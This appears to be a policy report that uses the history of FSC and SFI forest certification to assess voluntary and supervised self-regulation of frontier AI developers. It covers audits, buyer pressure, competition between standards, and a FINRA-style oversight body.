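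The forestry record supports this fairly well, since SFI came to cover the same subjects as FSC but did not match most of FSC's limits on logging. SFI's rules on harvest levels and imperilled species were partial exceptions.

Anthropic's revision of its safety framework also fits this pattern. The company dropped its commitment to pause, which was probably its most expensive promise, but continued to assess and report on risks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the others face market pressure to follow.

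The same paper acknowledges that developers have built testing programmes that no law required. These programmes are expensive, so cost alone doesn't determine what companies adopt. But a company can test a model thoroughly and still decide for itself whether to release it.

Laws don't necessarily fill this gap. Illinois lists subjects that a framework must address but sets no danger thresholds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act relies unusually heavily on technical standards and codes that industry helps shape, and that companies keep considerable discretion over how to meet them.

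### An independent rival and demanding buyers

A company has little reason to accept an expensive rule if it loses nothing by refusing. An independent standard lets critics compare the company's rules with stricter ones, and large buyers can penalize the company if its rules are weaker. Industry standards should therefore become stricter when there is both an independent standard and pressure from large buyers.

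The forest record suggests, but does not prove, that outside pressure can make an industry's own standards stricter. Home Depot's purchasing policy helped put pressure on SFI, and Chile's industry scheme became stricter after critical outside reviews. But American legislators were also pressing the industry, and Fischer and Lyon's model predicts that a strict rival will weaken an industry standard.

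Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that buyers could also drive AI certification. Their example is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how securely a service company handles its customers' data. If buyers valued AI certificates in the same way, developers might seek them before a law requires them.

However, SOC 2 mostly protects the customer who asks for it. A bank that buys a chatbot has a strong reason to ask whether its clients' data will leak. It has much less reason to pay extra for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the bank faces no more of that danger than anyone else. Buyers on their own will probably demand privacy and reliability more than protection against catastrophe. Campaigners might change that, as they did at Home Depot.

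An independent scheme can also loosen its own rules. Mongabay's *Critics say FSC update risks weakening accountability for forest harm* (2025) reports on a change to FSC's guidance about which businesses belong to the same corporate group. The guidance matters when an uncertified subsidiary or affiliate of a certified company breaks FSC's forestry rules. Activists fear that the change will let companies with a history of deforestation present themselves as green. An independent AI scheme could face similar pressure to loosen its rules if it depended on developers choosing to join.

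### If any certificate will do

Suppose a government department will spend $50 million a year on an AI system but will buy only from a certified developer. A strict certificate costs the developer $20 million a year in tests and delays, and a lenient one costs $2 million. If the department accepts either, the developer can qualify with the lenient one and save $18 million a year. If the department instead names the tests it wants, a certificate that doesn't include them won't qualify, and the people who run the lenient scheme have a reason to add them.

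This argument depends on buyers treating the certificates as equal and on developers being free to choose. Procter & Gamble gave its suppliers such a choice when it praised all the forest schemes it used. NRDC's *Canada Is Undermining Meaningful Certification* complains that Canada similarly presents all its voluntary forest certificates as strong signs of sustainability. NRDC favours FSC, but the effect it describes is plausible, since a buyer who believes that all the certificates are strong has no reason to compare the schemes.

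Accepting only one scheme causes other problems, as the shortage of FSC wood and LEED's FSC-only credit showed. The forest record therefore supports having buyers set conditions more than it supports giving one scheme a monopoly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set standards and certify AI developers. A certified developer would receive a legal safe harbour, which the private body could withdraw if the developer broke its rules. According to the paper, competition between the bodies would limit compliance costs and encourage experiments. Forestry suggests that developers might also move to the body with the easiest rules, so the result would depend heavily on the minimum standard the commission set.

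Competition could lower the quality of auditors' training too. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) point to two organisations that already offered certificates covering AI auditing, and they expect more to follow. They worry that rival programmes will lower their standards to offer cheaper and faster training, and they want governments to set minimum requirements.

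### Rules, audits and results

A written rule has little effect if nobody notices when a company breaks it, or if the company loses nothing when caught. Auditors who depend on the company for their fees have a reason not to look closely. The text of a standard is therefore a poor guide to its results unless strong audits support it.

Evidence from forestry supports this. Many certified family owners in Sweden apparently left too few trees standing, and FSC's own audit firms differed widely in rigour. In Chile, similar bans had different results, but this is weaker evidence about audits because cooperation with environmental groups may explain the difference.

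Even a rigorous audit can miss the main danger if the standard does not cover it. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) describes the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory, which killed 1,134 workers. An audit firm had checked the site against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure, so even more thorough auditors would have had no duty to examine it.

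AI auditing may be vulnerable to both problems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed writing on audits of AI systems and found more than 28 approaches, aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and over half didn't specify the auditor's role. But about two thirds of the documents were concepts or proposals, so commercial practice may be more orderly.

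Outside investigators exposed failures in forestry that auditors had missed. Independent researchers who examine AI models have less freedom to investigate. Brundage and colleagues say some researchers fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or take legal action against them for testing its models in good faith.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Regulators and journalists can watch them more closely than they could watch thousands of forest owners, and the companies can more easily agree on common rules. But if one of them leaves a scheme, the scheme may no longer cover a large share of the danger. Customers also have few alternative suppliers, whereas B&Q could replace most of the companies that sold it wood. And researchers will struggle to measure what an AI standard achieves, because there are too few developers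 to match dozens of certified ones with similar uncertified ones.

Some retailers demand FSC certification by name, but large AI customers do not demand any independent safety standard this way. This makes AI companies less likely to tighten their own standards voluntarily. A government could provide a standard to compare them against, and the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted, may come to serve this purpose.

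Measurement is also less settled for AI than for forestry. An auditor can measure a stream buffer, but Faveri and colleagues note that nobody has established what score an AI system needs to pass. This is a good reason for companies to oppose precise limits, though they can also use it as an excuse. Some rules, such as a minimum period of testing before release, don't require a pass score.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest certification tiers like LEED's. An AI system that did well on safety and transparency but lacked long-term evidence would get an entry-level certificate. That would give buyers a more accurate picture than a simple pass, but only if they paid attention to the level.

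AI changes quickly, which is an argument for letting companies write their own rules, since they can revise them quickly. In a letter to BuildingGreen, *SFI Takes Issue with Recent Wood Certification Report*, SFI complained that FSC's American standard had been under revision since 2018 and faced another delay. The revised standard took effect in 2026, and no AI standard could wait that long. But companies could also use that speed to weaken their rules. Audit findings go out of date too, so Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and uses that the evaluators examined.

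Some AI harms could be irreversible. FSC gives a forest owner three months to correct most major faults, which would be far too late if a model had already helped somebody start an epidemic. Forests can suffer permanent losses too, as when loggers fell ancient trees, but the damage from one site is usually local. The possibility of irreversible harm favours checking models before release and giving somebody the power to block a release. It also makes SFI's decade of gradual improvement less reassuring.

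People harmed by an AI disaster might never have bought an AI product, so customers can't fully represent them. Forestry has the same problem on a smaller scale, and FSC responded by giving social and environmental groups two thirds of the votes. Brundage and colleagues want the body that supervises AI auditors to have significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

### Which problems can private rules solve?

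*Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection*, by Grabs, Auld and Cashore, reviews several theories of private regulation, including a group that distinguishes coordination problems from cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by following the same rule, so the rule needs little enforcement. A shared format for reporting flaws in AI models is probably an example, because it saves time for both developers and their customers.

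In a cooperation problem, everyone gains if all follow the rule, but each gains more by breaking it. Suppose two competing developers must each decide whether to spend three more months testing a new model. The table shows one developer's profit in invented units.

| | Competitor tests | Competitor skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 8 | 3 |
| Developer skips the tests | 10 | 6 |

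The developer earns more by skipping the tests whatever its competitor does. Both therefore skip them and earn 6, although each would earn 8 if both tested. A voluntary standard doesn't solve this if either developer can leave without penalty. A fine of 4 for skipping would solve it, because skipping would then earn 6 against a competitor that tests and 2 against one that doesn't, less than testing earns in either case.

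Fear of an accident or a lawsuit could also make testing worthwhile without a fine. Grabs and colleagues describe other theories that are more optimistic about companies. In one, firms that publicly accept a norm find it hard to reject later, and repeated discussion changes what they want. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment is evidence against relying on this effect, though a single case can't refute a theory about change over many years.

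Grabs and colleagues also report that efforts to align competing schemes often focus more on how the schemes write their rules than on what the rules require. FSC and SFI fit this pattern, since their governance is now more alike than their logging rules.

### The case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They accept that these standards are voluntary and may be captured by industry, but say the fair comparison is with real governments, which also make mistakes. In the 1990s, for example, the US government promoted an encryption system that would give law enforcement access to private messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government soon abandoned it.

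Mueller and Yoo think experts close to the technology can write better rules and correct them sooner, and that competition helps select the best ones. Wi-Fi became the main standard for connecting devices to local networks because it had better range and speed than Bluetooth. But that was largely a coordination problem, since customers immediately notice a poor connection. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that other AI standards would impose costs without immediately benefiting the companies that adopt them.

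They answer the fear of a race to the bottom partly with a scenario much like the history of FSC and SFI. Companies leave for a more lenient body, while campaigners and academics stay and write a stricter standard. Companies that use the lenient standard then risk a public backlash and, eventually, regulation, so they have a reason to cooperate.

American timber companies faced a backlash and SFI improved, but the companies kept their own scheme and its limits on logging, which were generally looser than FSC's. The forest record therefore supports Mueller and Yoo's claim that a backlash can raise a weak standard, but not the hope that it will make that standard as strict as its rival.

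The threat of regulation may work better for AI, because several states have already passed laws. Developers can also face lawsuits, and Mueller and Yoo note that courts may treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care. But federal support for self-regulation makes the threat of federal regulation less credible. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House agreement a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

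Aviation and nuclear power are more encouraging examples than forestry. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude that industry groups have been key to improving safety in both industries, and that AI developers' expertise and resources could serve a similar purpose. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, so each operator has a reason to care about the others' safety. Timber companies have less reason to, because bad logging at one site rarely threatens the whole industry. AI developers may be in the same position as nuclear operators.

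But airlines and nuclear operators also have powerful public regulators. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that American nuclear operators created their self-regulatory organisation only after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still monitors them closely. The success of both industries is better evidence about private rules that supplement public ones than about private rules alone.

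Coglianese is more cautious in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, which he presented at a workshop on AI governance. He found modest participation and apparently small environmental effects in forest certification, LEED and the ISO 14001 management standard. Participation may be less of a problem in AI, where six companies have already signed the White House commitment. Coglianese also accepts that voluntary rules can be better than nothing where a law isn't possible.

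### The case for supervised self-regulation

Thomas proposes a body that the industry would run under government supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every American brokerage firm must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve its rules and can hear appeals against its decisions.

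Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need approval first and often take a few months. If an AI standards body worked this way, it could update a test quickly, but companies could not weaken the test unnoticed.

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would make large developers join the body. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological danger, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The body could suspend a model released without those tests, and the supervising agency could go to court if the body did nothing. Compulsory membership and penalties would address the cooperation problem, since no company could gain by leaving.

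Forestry shows why supervision matters. The timber industry's association made the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) compulsory for its members, but it also controlled the rules, and they didn't require much.

Industry could capture Thomas's body too, because perhaps a dozen powerful companies would each have a seat on its board. Thomas would add independent directors and protect whistleblowers, and he argues that the government could watch a dozen members far more easily than FINRA's 3,000. He admits that FINRA failed to catch the fraudster Bernie Madoff. The plan also needs Congress to pass a law and an agency to be willing to overrule some of the world's most valuable companies, and it isn't certain that either will happen.

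Stan reports that the standards body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is modelled on FINRA. If it launches without government oversight, it will lack one of FINRA's most important features and in that respect resemble SFI in its early years. Its founders could still write strict rules, but nothing outside the industry would stop them from relaxing the rules later.

### What would count against the prediction?

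The left-hand column below lists how AI companies can be expected to act, based on the forest record, if no law compels them to act otherwise. This prediction is the report's own inference, and the right-hand column lists observations that would count against it.

| Predicted conduct | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A shared standard covers the critics' main subjects but lets each company set its own danger thresholds | The standard sets common thresholds and stops the release of models that exceed them |
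| Companies choose their auditors and control what they publish | Companies pay into a common fund, and auditors choose what to publish |
| Companies relax expensive rules when a competitor moves ahead | A company keeps a profitable model off the market for months because of its rules, while competitors release theirs |
| Where customers accept any certificate, companies choose the cheapest | Companies pay for a stricter certificate that brings them no extra customers |

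A delay alone would prove little, because companies also postpone products for commercial reasons. The delay would be much stronger evidence if the company had published the rule beforehand and an outside evaluator confirmed that the rule caused it. Conduct that a law required wouldn't be evidence either way.

The founding documents of the planned standards body could provide an early test, because they should show whether outsiders hold a majority on its board, whether the body can stop a release, and what a member loses by leaving.
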